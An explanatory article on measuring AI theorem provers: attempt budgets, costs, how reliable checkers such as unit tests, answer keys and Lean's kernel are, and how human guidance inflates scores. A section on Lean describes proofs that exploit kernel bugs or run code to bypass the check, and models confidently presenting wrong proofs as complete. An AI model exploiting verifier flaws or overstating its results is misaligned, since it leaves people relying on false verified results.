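The first language-model provers, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-f in 2020, suggested single tactics inside a search. Once models could write whole proofs, a script could easily run more attempts by resending the same prompt. By 2025, developers were reporting scores on high-school competition problems with 3,200 attempts per problem for Goedel-Prover-SFT, 8,192 for several larger provers and 25,600 for the Self-play Theorem Prover. On a test of 244 problems, 25,600 attempts per problem is more than six million attempted proofs.

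Allowing this many attempts often helped little. Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 57.6% of the problems with 32 attempts at each and 62.7% with 3,200. On the harder PutnamBench, InternLM 7B solved four of 672 problems with 4,096 attempts at each.

General-purpose models then became good enough at Lean to use error messages well, and developers shifted compute from making many attempts to extending each one. The number of attempts, k, fell back to one or a handful. Total compute did not necessarily fall, because a single attempt could now run for days.

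### miniF2F with and without k

miniF2F is a set of 488 competition problems stated in Lean, of which 244 form the test set. They come from American high-school competitions and the International Mathematical Olympiad, among others. Newer models have nearly exhausted it, but it shows the effect of k clearly because many developers have published scores at several budgets. *Pythagoras-Prover* collects these. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

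| Model | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Largest reported budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | – | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 92.6% | 93.0% (2,048) |

Pythagoras-Prover-32B scores about 90% with 32 attempts, the 4B version with 2,048, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with 8,192. Without the attempt counts, the three models would look equally good, even though the 4B model needed 64 times as many attempts as the 32B model.

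The record of 93.03% means that Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 227 of the 244 problems at least once at its largest budget, compared with 225 for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and 217 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at theirs. With 32 attempts each, the three models solved 219, 215 and 201. Their order is the same in both cases, so large values of k did not create the ranking, but they did narrow the gaps. DeepSeek's model trailed the leader by 18 problems with 32 attempts and by 10 at the largest budgets, where it had four times as many attempts as the leader.

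Thirty-two attempts is already generous. On FATE-M, the easiest part of a collection of algebra theorems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 25.3% of the theorems with one attempt per theorem and 62.7% with 64 attempts.

### Units on the PutnamBench leaderboard

On PutnamBench, the budget column of the leaderboard mixes several units. These are some of the entries from January 2026.

| Prover | Solved (of 672) | Budget as listed |
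|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover, $1,400 limit | 668 | average $68 |
| Aleph Prover, $400 limit | 637 | average $54 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 H20 days per problem |
| Aleph Prover, $100 limit | 500 | average $23 |
| Hilbert | 462 | avg pass@1840 |
| Seed-Prover | 329 | MEDIUM |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | pass@1, avg. 100 tool calls |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | pass@184 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | pass@1024 |

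The entry for Seed-Prover 1.5 measures hardware time, since an H20 is an Nvidia chip. "MEDIUM" is a setting in the older Seed-Prover. Hilbert's 1,840 is an average over problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2's 184 is a fixed number of attempts, each with up to three proofs. Ax-Prover's 100 tool calls include both library searches and Lean checks.

Comparing results by the listed units can be misleading, because one attempt can use far more computing than another. Judged by k, Ax-Prover's 91 problems with one attempt look far better than Goedel-Prover-V2's 86 with 184, but the table doesn't show how much computing a tool call involved. Hilbert, a more extreme case, breaks theorems into subgoals and breaks those that fail into smaller ones. According to Requena and colleagues, its developers also report a score of 55.9% at pass@1, with a single attempt using up to 1.88 billion tokens. Pythagoras-Prover-32B's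 2,048 attempts, at 18,700 tokens each, use about 38 million in total, so one Hilbert attempt could use nearly fifty times as many tokens as all of them combined.

The three Aleph entries are easier to interpret because they show the same system at different spending limits. Raising the limit from $100 to $400 per problem brought 137 more solutions, and raising it to $1,400 brought another 31. Moalla and colleagues point out that the three average costs cover only the problems Aleph solved. At the $100 limit, Aleph solved 500 of the 660 problems then in the benchmark. If each of the 160 failures used the full $100, the average cost over all the problems was about $42 instead of $23.

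### OProver's samples of many proofs

In *OProver*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a prover to correct its own proofs. In each round, the model receives the theorem, some proofs of similar theorems, its last proof and the errors Lean reported. The researchers count the whole series as one sample, which succeeds if any of its proofs passes. Counted this way, OProver-32B scores 93.3% on the miniF2F test set at pass@32, slightly above the 93.0% that Pythagoras-Prover-32B reached with 2,048 attempts.

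The comparison changes if each sample may contain only one proof. When Ma and colleagues imposed this limit to measure the value of error feedback, OProver-32B's score fell to 88.4%, below the 89.8% that Pythagoras-Prover-32B reached with 32 attempts. On PutnamBench, OProver's score fell from 11.3% to 7.0%, or about 47 problems, while Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 48 with 32 attempts. Most of OProver's lead at pass@32 therefore comes from the extra proofs inside each sample. Learning to use them well is still an achievement, but k doesn't show how many proofs each sample contained.

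To control for this, Ma and colleagues define a total budget B as the number of rounds R multiplied by the number of samples k. For each B, they report the best score over all ways of dividing it:

BestPass(B) = the highest Pass(R, k) with R × k = B

A budget of 256 attempts allows 256 single proofs, 32 samples of eight rounds or 16 samples of 16 rounds. At that budget, OProver-32B's best score was 92.8% on miniF2F and 11.3% on PutnamBench. Its pass@32 scores are very close to these, so the fair comparison for them is with other provers' scores at a few hundred attempts.

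The best division of the budget depended on how hard the problems were. On four of the five benchmarks, 16 rounds per sample worked best at all but the smallest budgets. On PutnamBench, the hardest, 32 samples of eight rounds scored 11.3%, while 16 samples of 16 rounds scored 10.7%. When a series of corrections rarely succeeds, starting a new series helps more than extending an existing one.

Choosing the best division after seeing the scores slightly overstates the system's performance, since a user would have to choose in advance. The budget also counts all rounds equally, although later ones have longer prompts. The budget is still much more informative than k.

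Small differences between provers at the same k may also be unreliable. When Ma and colleagues reran Goedel-Prover-V2-32B on miniF2F, it scored 85.8% at pass@32, compared with the 88.1% in the table above. That gap is wider than the one between Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Pythagoras-Prover-32B.

### Converting attempts into tokens and Lean calls

With 32 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-V2 in self-correction mode solved 57 problems and Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 48. These two systems are a good test of whether counting attempts in a common unit changes which one ranks higher.

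*Pythagoras-Prover* gives the average length of each round. The three rounds of a Goedel attempt produce about 18,400, 21,600 and 23,800 tokens, or 63,800 in total, while one Pythagoras attempt produces 18,700. Thirty-two Goedel attempts therefore generate about 2.04 million tokens and send up to 96 proofs to Lean. With 64 attempts, Pythagoras-Prover-32B generates 1.2 million tokens and sends 64 proofs to Lean. It solves 59 problems, two more than Goedel, with fewer tokens and Lean calls, which reverses their order.

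Generated tokens are not a perfect measure of computing, because a token costs more when more text comes before it. To produce each token, the model compares it with all the earlier ones. For a prompt of m tokens and an output of a tokens, the number of comparisons is roughly

m × a + a(a + 1)/2

A Goedel attempt requires about 1,060 million comparisons with the prompt and the growing output, and a Pythagoras attempt requires 181 million. A Goedel attempt also uses three times as many Lean calls and 3.4 times as many generated tokens, compared with 5.9 times as many comparisons.

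At larger budgets, the choice among these units matters:

| | Goedel-Prover-V2, 184 attempts | Pythagoras-Prover-32B, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 86 | 88 |
| Proofs sent to Lean | up to 552 | 1,024 |
| Tokens generated | 11.7 million | 19.2 million |
| Comparisons | 195 billion | 185 billion |

*Pythagoras-Prover* uses the last row to argue that fresh starts match or beat self-correction when budgets are equal. By the other two measures, its model had the larger budget. With as many tokens as Goedel-Prover-V2, the model could have made 627 attempts. Interpolating linearly between its results at 64 and 1,024 attempts, on a logarithmic scale, suggests that it would have solved about 83 problems, slightly fewer than Goedel-Prover-V2. A difference of two or three problems out of 672 is too small to settle the matter either way.

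The conversion makes a much larger difference for Hilbert and AxProverBase. At pass@1, Hilbert leads by 55.9% to 54.7%. When Requena and colleagues limited both to a million tokens per problem, AxProverBase solved about 40% and Hilbert about 15%. Hilbert needed roughly a hundred times as many tokens to match AxProverBase's best score, but it reached 70% with its full budget. The two systems use different models, and Hilbert's are older, so the comparison shows which system uses tokens more efficiently but not which design is better.

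### Solve rates under a spending limit

Token prices vary between models and between types of token within the same model. For GPT-5.5, *h1* lists $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for input the server has kept from an earlier call, and $30 for output. Moalla and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of all their runs in dollars, pricing each type of token separately.

For each problem, they record the total cost, c, and the cost at which the validator first accepted a proof, a. With a limit of B dollars per problem, a problem counts as solved if a ≤ B, and the average cost is the mean of min(c, B) over all problems. This average includes the cost of failures up to the limit, which avoids the difficulty with Aleph's averages.

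A single attempt then yields a different score at each level of spending. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 69.5% of PutnamBench at an average of $0.40 per problem, 82.4% at $0.69 and 89.0% at $1.08. With GPT-5.5, it solved 87.5% at $5.28, 95.5% at $6.63 and 99.7% at $9.17. Pass@1 scores of 89.0% and 99.7%, reported without these costs, would not show that DeepSeek is the better choice for someone with a dollar per problem and GPT-5.5 for someone with ten.

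Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with Goedel-Architect, which plans a set of lemmas and may revise the plan up to 16 times within one attempt. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, both systems reached 75.6%, h1 for $0.46 and Goedel-Architect for $0.44. At a higher budget, h1 solved 598 problems in one attempt each for $1.08, while Goedel-Architect, with help from informal proofs, solved 597 in four attempts each for $1.47. Counting attempts makes h1 look four times as efficient, but it cost 27% less. The 27% figure is approximate because the h1 researchers had to estimate how much input their own server could have reused.

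A few problems can account for much of a benchmark's cost. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems in single attempts. The researchers ran eight more attempts on each of the remaining two, one of which has since had its statement corrected. Seven of the eight attempts succeeded on one problem and one of the eight on the other. They estimated that these two problems added $5,839, which nearly doubled the average cost per problem from $9.17 to $17.86.

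Leaving out failed attempts has an equally large effect on the reported cost. Claude Opus 4.7 in h1 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition within four attempts, at an average of $105.82 per problem. When Moalla and colleagues selected the best of six attempts and counted only the successful ones, the same score cost $29.01.

On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a single long h1 attempt per problem reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Reaching the same rate with three shorter attempts per problem cost $202. Repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets. In OProver's results, too, the best balance between the length and number of attempts depended on the problems and the budget.

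Systems can rank differently by cost than by time. Li and colleagues tested MerLean-Prover on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, and reported its time and cost alongside those of OpenGauss, an open-source agent. Both figures are available for four theorems that both systems proved. MerLean-Prover took 200 minutes in total and OpenGauss took 240, but MerLean-Prover cost $213, almost four times as much as OpenGauss at $56. It was more expensive because it rereads a large amount of stored text after every change of plan, which takes little time but adds to the cost.

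A time limit can also make a prover sometimes fail on a theorem it reliably proves when given longer. Li and colleagues ran MerLean-Prover eight times on one of these theorems, and it succeeded every time, taking between 3.27 and 4.40 hours. Under the benchmark's official four-hour limit, at least one of those runs would have counted as a failure. An earlier trial on the same theorem took 17 hours.

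### A search by 10,000 agents

All these units are hard to apply when many agents work together. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Moalla and colleagues write in their account of it that about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

If all the agents worked throughout, their work totaled 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent. The longest successful h1 attempt took slightly more elapsed time, at 95 hours, but h1 runs only one agent at a time.

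The result could count as pass@1, because one search produced one solution, but that label would omit almost everything about the budget. Counting the 10,000 agents as 10,000 attempts would also be wrong, since the pass@k formula assumes independent attempts and these agents shared their work. A mathematician who ran one agent on the same problem for 88 hours would use about a ten-thousandth of the budget, and the success of the full search doesn't show how likely that agent would be to find a proof.

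## What the proof checker or answer key contributes

Anyone who retries a model until it succeeds needs a way to recognise success, because a wrong solution can look like a right one. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong solutions, the search can stop at one of them. How often this happens depends on how accurate the checker is and how often the model is right.

### The share of accepted solutions that are correct

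Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p. The checker accepts every correct solution, but it also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. An attempt then has a probability p of ending the search with a correct solution and a probability (1 − p)f of ending it with a wrong one. Otherwise the checker rejects the attempt and the search continues. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is therefore

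p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones (f = 1%), and 30% of a model's solutions are correct (p = 30%), then 0.3/0.307, or about 98%, of the accepted solutions are correct. For a weaker model with p = 1%, the share is 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%, because the model produces 99 wrong solutions for every correct one and the checker accepts, on average, one of the 99.

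More attempts don't change this ratio. With p and f both at 1%, a single attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct solution that the checker accepts and a 0.99% chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts. With a limit of 100 attempts, those chances rise to 43.5% and 43.1%, with a 13.4% chance that the checker accepts nothing.

The harder the problem, the more reliable the checker has to be. If one attempt in a million is correct and the checker accepts 1% of wrong attempts, only about one accepted solution in 10,000 is correct. For half of the accepted solutions to be correct, the checker would have to accept only about one wrong attempt in a million. A sound checker accepts no wrong attempts, so every accepted solution is correct, however rarely the model succeeds.

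Rejecting correct solutions does less damage. The search takes longer, but the user can keep generating attempts until the checker accepts a correct one.

The rate f measures how often the model's mistakes are of a kind that the tests miss, so it depends on the model and the problem as well as on the tests. Unit tests normally give the same verdict each time they run on the same program, so running them again would not catch these mistakes.

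### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval, the 164 problems on which OpenAI tested Codex, and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker, and extended versions with many more tests, already built by other researchers, to decide which accepted programs were really correct. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family and Code Llama.

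HumanEval's original tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. One problem required a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Across model families, the less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of retries will let the weak model match the strong one. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

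They speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption. If the tests accept a quarter of every model's wrong programs, 97% of the accepted programs are correct for a model with p = 90%, but only 63% are correct for a model with p = 30%.

The ratio stays constant only for a single problem. Over a set of problems, the accepted solutions get worse as attempts increase, because the easy problems drop out early and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In it, 58% of the problems are easy, with p = 87%, and 42% are hard, with p = 13%. The tests accept 25% of wrong programs in both groups. Their numbers imply the following:

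| Attempt | Problems that gain an accepted correct program | Problems that gain an accepted wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All later attempts | 4.4% | 7.3% |

From the third attempt on, the search adds more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the user shouldn't run the model at all. With harm set at four times the benefit, the best limit in the measured data was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted.

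A benchmark that scores programs with the same weak tests hides all of this, because it counts the wrong programs as successes. The Codex scores of 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 attempts relied on HumanEval's original tests, so both probably count some wrong programs as successes. Wrong programs probably make up a larger share of the successes in the 100-attempt score.

### Answers that a model can guess

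An answer key checks only the final answer. If the key is right, it never accepts a wrong answer, but it will accept a right answer that came from bad reasoning or no reasoning at all.

Suppose a problem has 1,000 equally likely answers. A random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 random guesses is right is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A model could therefore reach a pass@1,000 of 63% on such problems without any ability to solve them, and it would reach 100% if it never repeated a guess.

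Some answers are also more common than others, which makes real benchmarks easier to guess. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters on the same 128 competition problems from MATH on which Brown and colleagues had run small models thousands of times. The guesses were the most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set, regardless of the question.

A list of 1,000 answers contained the right one for 73% of the problems. Llama-3-70B solved 97% with 1,000 attempts per problem. Ten attempts from Llama plus 990 guesses from the list solved 91%, only six percentage points less.

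To separate ability from guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale each score. If m is the model's score and g is the score of the list with the same number of answers, the rescaled score is

(m − g) / (1 − g)

This score is zero for a model that does no better than the list. It was 89% for Llama-3-70B at 1,000 attempts and below zero for every Pythia model. Pythia-160M's 57% with 10,000 attempts looks much less impressive, since the list reaches 73% with 1,000 answers.

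The researchers also read ten solutions by Pythia-12B that reached the right answer, and nine of them used wrong reasoning. In a problem about two cyclists, the model derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to match the answer key.

The comparison somewhat favours the list because it never repeats an answer, while a model often does. Stronger models also tend to reach right answers by valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B's solutions with correct final answers to school-level word problems and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. Guessing matters most when a weak model gets many attempts at problems with short, common answers. The measure CoT-Pass@k guards against guessing by counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

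Open problems have no answer key, so some benchmarks choose problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph or a formula. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that passing such a test may still fall short of a proof. HorizonMath, for example, accepts a formula if it matches a known number to many digits, which is strong evidence but does not rule out coincidence. Such a test also can't confirm that no suitable object exists, so a model that correctly concludes this gets no credit. *FrontierMath Erdős* instead requires a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

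### What can go wrong with a Lean proof

Lean checks the reasoning, so guessing the right conclusion isn't enough to pass. For ordinary proofs, f is effectively zero. But Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove the theorem its readers have in mind.

The formal statement may not match the intended theorem. Retries make this worse, because a search over many problems will find the ones whose statements are accidentally easy. Suppose someone tries a prover on 1,000 open problems, of which 30 have faulty statements that it can easily prove. If it can also solve 1% of the other 970, Lean will accept about 40 proofs. All of them will be valid, but 30 will prove something other than the intended theorem.

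Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent settled a question by Paul Erdős about the density of a set of numbers. Mathematicians use several definitions of density. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

A proof may also rest on an added assumption. Lean lets a user declare an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof. Its own logic relies on three standard axioms, and a command lists any others that a theorem uses. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. This matters because, according to the Lean Language Reference, the editor's tick marks appear beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on is unfinished. An extra axiom can be legitimate if it stands for a published result that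 is too hard to formalise, but Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's chat forum that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Finally, a submission may interfere with the check. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and these could change how Lean reads the statement or bypass the kernel. The Lean reference manual's advice for possibly malicious proofs also covers unreviewed AI-written proofs.

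### How Comparator guards against these failures

Comparator is a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. The problem setter writes a trusted file with the statement but no proof, and the prover submits a separate file. Comparator processes both in an isolated environment. It then checks that the two statements are identical, including every definition they depend on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It also rechecks the whole submission with the kernel, so it does not rely on anything that happened on the prover's side.

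Lean's *Comparator* blocks hidden axioms and most forms of interference, but it cannot check whether the trusted statement means what its author intended. In an example from its documentation, the prover must complete the sentence "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ___". The author wants "true" or "false", but a prover can write "the Riemann hypothesis is true", which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires a further check of any such answer, possibly by a person. In FrontierMath Erdős, software translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation against the original problem.

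The kernel can also contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple repeated calculation always leads to 1. The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug was reported. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a proof exploiting the bug could also pass Comparator. An independently written kernel had accepted the invalid proof too, because the version in use had an unrelated bug.

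The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes fixes for three more such flaws, which OpenAI found with its internal models. All three required deliberately constructed input, so a model that writes ordinary proofs is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to.

Some caution still makes sense for the hardest problems. If a statement is false, p is zero, so every accepted proof is wrong no matter how small f is. Checking with several kernels helps because a false proof must then pass all of them. In October, de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announced four additional kernels. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof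 under Breitner's supervision. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### Why a verified proof does not measure the prover

A valid proof looks the same whether the prover always succeeds or succeeds 1% of the time, as in the earlier theorem example, so readers can tell the two cases apart only from the record of attempts.

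In that example, Lean identified the one valid proof among 138 attempts. Methods for choosing among attempts without a checker are much weaker. One is to take the most common answer, but Stroebl and colleagues note that the gains from this quickly level off. It also doesn't work for proofs, which rarely match word for word. The checker's contribution is the difference between what a user can get from the model with it and without it, and when the model is right only once in a hundred attempts, that difference is most of the result.

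Lean can also make a model look worse at mathematics than it is. A model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, or the argument may need a standard theorem that Lean's mathematical library lacks. The model would then have to prove that theorem first, which can take more work than the original argument. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores on their benchmark may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. A success probability measured with Lean therefore depends on skill in Lean as well as skill in mathematics.

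Lean can accept a proof that nobody understands. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until one has studied the proof.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Lean checks only proofs written in Lean, but AI developers often publish a prose proof alongside the Lean version, and readers may assume that both have been checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two can differ. An AI system that translates a prose argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can succeed by replacing a faulty step with a different one. The paper reports that OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its prose proof. The theorem that Lean accepted still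 stands, but its acceptance doesn't show that the steps in the prose are correct.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. A mathematician can still compare one prose statement with its Lean version, though comparing a whole proof takes far more work.

Many AI-written proofs have no Lean version. According to Xena, about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

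For a prose proof, the checker is a person or another model, and the more plausible attempts it sees, the more likely it is to accept at least one wrong proof. Suppose a referee accepts 5% of wrong proofs and the theorem is so hard for the model that practically every attempt is wrong. The chance that the referee has accepted a wrong proof is 40% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. If two referees must both approve and they err independently, the chance after 100 attempts is 22%. Real referees don't err independently, since an error subtle enough to fool one is more likely to fool the other.

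Human referees also tire, and they accept more wrong proofs near the end of the pile than at the start. A model grader doesn't tire, but it misses some kinds of error, and a long search will eventually produce one of them. Expert panels such as the one in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished results, have to repeat their work for every new system.

The number of attempts therefore matters more for a prose proof than for a Lean proof. Suppose half the theorems in a collection have p = 50%, the other half have p = 0.1%, and the referee again accepts 5% of wrong proofs. A proof accepted on the first attempt has an 87% chance of being correct. If the first acceptance comes on the twentieth attempt, the theorem is almost certainly from the harder half, and the chance falls to about 2%. With a sound checker, the chance would be 100% in both cases, and the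 number of attempts would only be evidence of how capable the prover is.

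## What reprompting and human guidance add

When a checker rejects a proof, the user can send the model anything from "try again" to the key idea of a correct proof. If the model then succeeds, some of the credit may belong to the user.

### How much each kind of retry tells the model

Resampling gives the model no new information. "Try again" contains little information by itself, but if a user sends it only after failures, it tells the model that its last answer was wrong. An error report also shows where the attempt went wrong. A hint supplies a fact or an idea, and a suggested strategy gives an outline of the proof.

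The information that reprompting and human guidance add can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A person who picks one of k outputs supplies at most log2(k) bits, because that many yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item among k. Choosing between two proofs supplies at most one bit, and choosing among 8,192, one of the larger sample counts used on miniF2F, supplies at most 13.

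Making k attempts can multiply the chance of success by at most k, so each extra bit of selection can at most double it. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a proof on each attempt, 8,192 attempts still give it less than a 1 in 100,000 chance. Suppose a mathematician then adds a sentence naming a lemma that the model has overlooked, and the chance per attempt rises to 50%. Without the hint, the model would have needed nearly 700 million attempts for the same chance. A sentence can do this because it can carry much more information than a choice among outputs. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits.

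Messages that only report failure carry very little information. If the user writes "wrong" after each failure and stops at the first success, only the number of failures varies. With a limit of 15 attempts, there are 16 possible outcomes, so the verdicts together carry at most four bits. An error report from Lean is longer, but Lean computes it from the proof the model has just written, and it rarely contains a new idea for proving the theorem.

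Guidance at several points in a proof adds up. Suppose a model proposes eight ways to continue at each of ten steps, and a mathematician picks one each time. Although the model proposes every idea, the mathematician's ten choices contribute up to 30 bits of information, as much as picking one finished proof from about a billion.

These figures are upper limits. A model may be unable to use the information in a message, and the figures count a bit from a mathematician's judgement the same as a bit from Lean.

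### Two experiments from 2023

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested whether the content of criticism matters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of 100 graph-colouring problems, which require colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. A program can check any answer exactly. With a single prompt, GPT-4 solved 16. When it also judged and revised its own answers, it solved almost none, because it rejected correct colourings along with wrong ones.

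When the program judged the answers and GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, the score rose to around 40. The score was about the same whether the program reported only that an answer was wrong, named one error or listed them all, even though the full lists contained far more than four bits. Drawing fifteen fresh samples and having the program pick out any correct answer worked about as well.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined earlier reports that models improve when they review their own answers. In some of those experiments, software compared each answer with the answer key and ended the review as soon as the answer was right. With this check, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school-level word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, its accuracy fell to 75.1% after one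 review and 74.7% after two. GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%.

The answer key kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. On a multiple-choice test with five options, it also ruled out wrong options. GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but replacing its wrong answers with random guesses would have worked nearly as well. Two guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of the errors on average, raising the score to about 88%.

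Newer models make better use of criticism, as Claude Opus 4.5's gains from Lean's error reports in AxProverBase showed.

### First Proof in February 2026

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, releasing ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. They gave people about a week to try AI systems on the questions, and the rules barred human mathematical input. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, in the organisers' own tests models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct.

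OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems with what its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes as "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and they passed material between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts to present. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation, and The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called the prompting "rule-breaking".

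Picking the best of a few finished proofs adds two or three bits of information per problem. The suggestion to retry a strategy probably helped more. The model came up with the strategy, but a person had to recognise it as promising, and the model was given that judgment before it wrote the proof. The experts' comments could in principle have supplied missing ideas, although OpenAI says they were meant to make the reasoning easier to verify.

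The model was also still in training. According to OpenAI, it could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start, then solved problem 6, and two days later solved problem 4. Later attempts therefore came from a stronger model, so the week's results don't show how likely any single version was to succeed.

OpenAI at first thought six of its proofs were probably correct. After the organisers published their commentary, it concluded that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, which left problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

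In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) pasted the questions unchanged into Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent built on Gemini, and did not interact with it while it worked. They ran two versions with different base models. Both produced solutions to the same six problems, and outside experts helped to judge the solutions.

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
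|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | misread the question |
| 7 | critically flawed | correct |
| 8 | inadequate | correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | correct | correct |
| 10 | correct | correct |

Version A solved four problems and version B solved five. The reported score is six because the researchers used their own expertise to choose a preferred solution to each problem. The choice mattered on only three problems, so three expert choices between two solutions were enough to raise the score by two over version A and one over version B. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and describe selection by experts as "a potentially huge performance advantage" separate from the AI's capability.

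Human selection can also reduce the computing needed to solve a problem. Two researchers solved problem 10 with the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model by sampling several answers and combining the best ones. Feng and colleagues report that the researchers' solution matched the best bound Aletheia had found on its own, with much less computing.

Some entrants published their prompts. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) includes prompts from a 48-hour effort in which one person directed two copies of Claude and used OpenAI's Codex as a verifier. The opening prompts contain encouragement but no mathematics, and the log records problem 10 as solved within half an hour.

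The lists from OpenAI and Google together cover eight of the ten problems. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* gives a more cautious total of at least six and adds that in some cases it was hard to tell the AI's own work from the mathematicians' guidance.

### Whether newer models catch their own mistakes

The 2023 experiments on self-correction left open whether better models could improve an answer without being told it was wrong. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe their attempt at the February problems. Their models often declared a proof complete too early and then accepted it on review. But when the researchers asked for an audit with "ruthless rigor", preferably from a different model, the auditor found errors even in proofs of statements it couldn't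 prove itself. The researchers ran no controlled comparison, and they decided when to ask for an audit.

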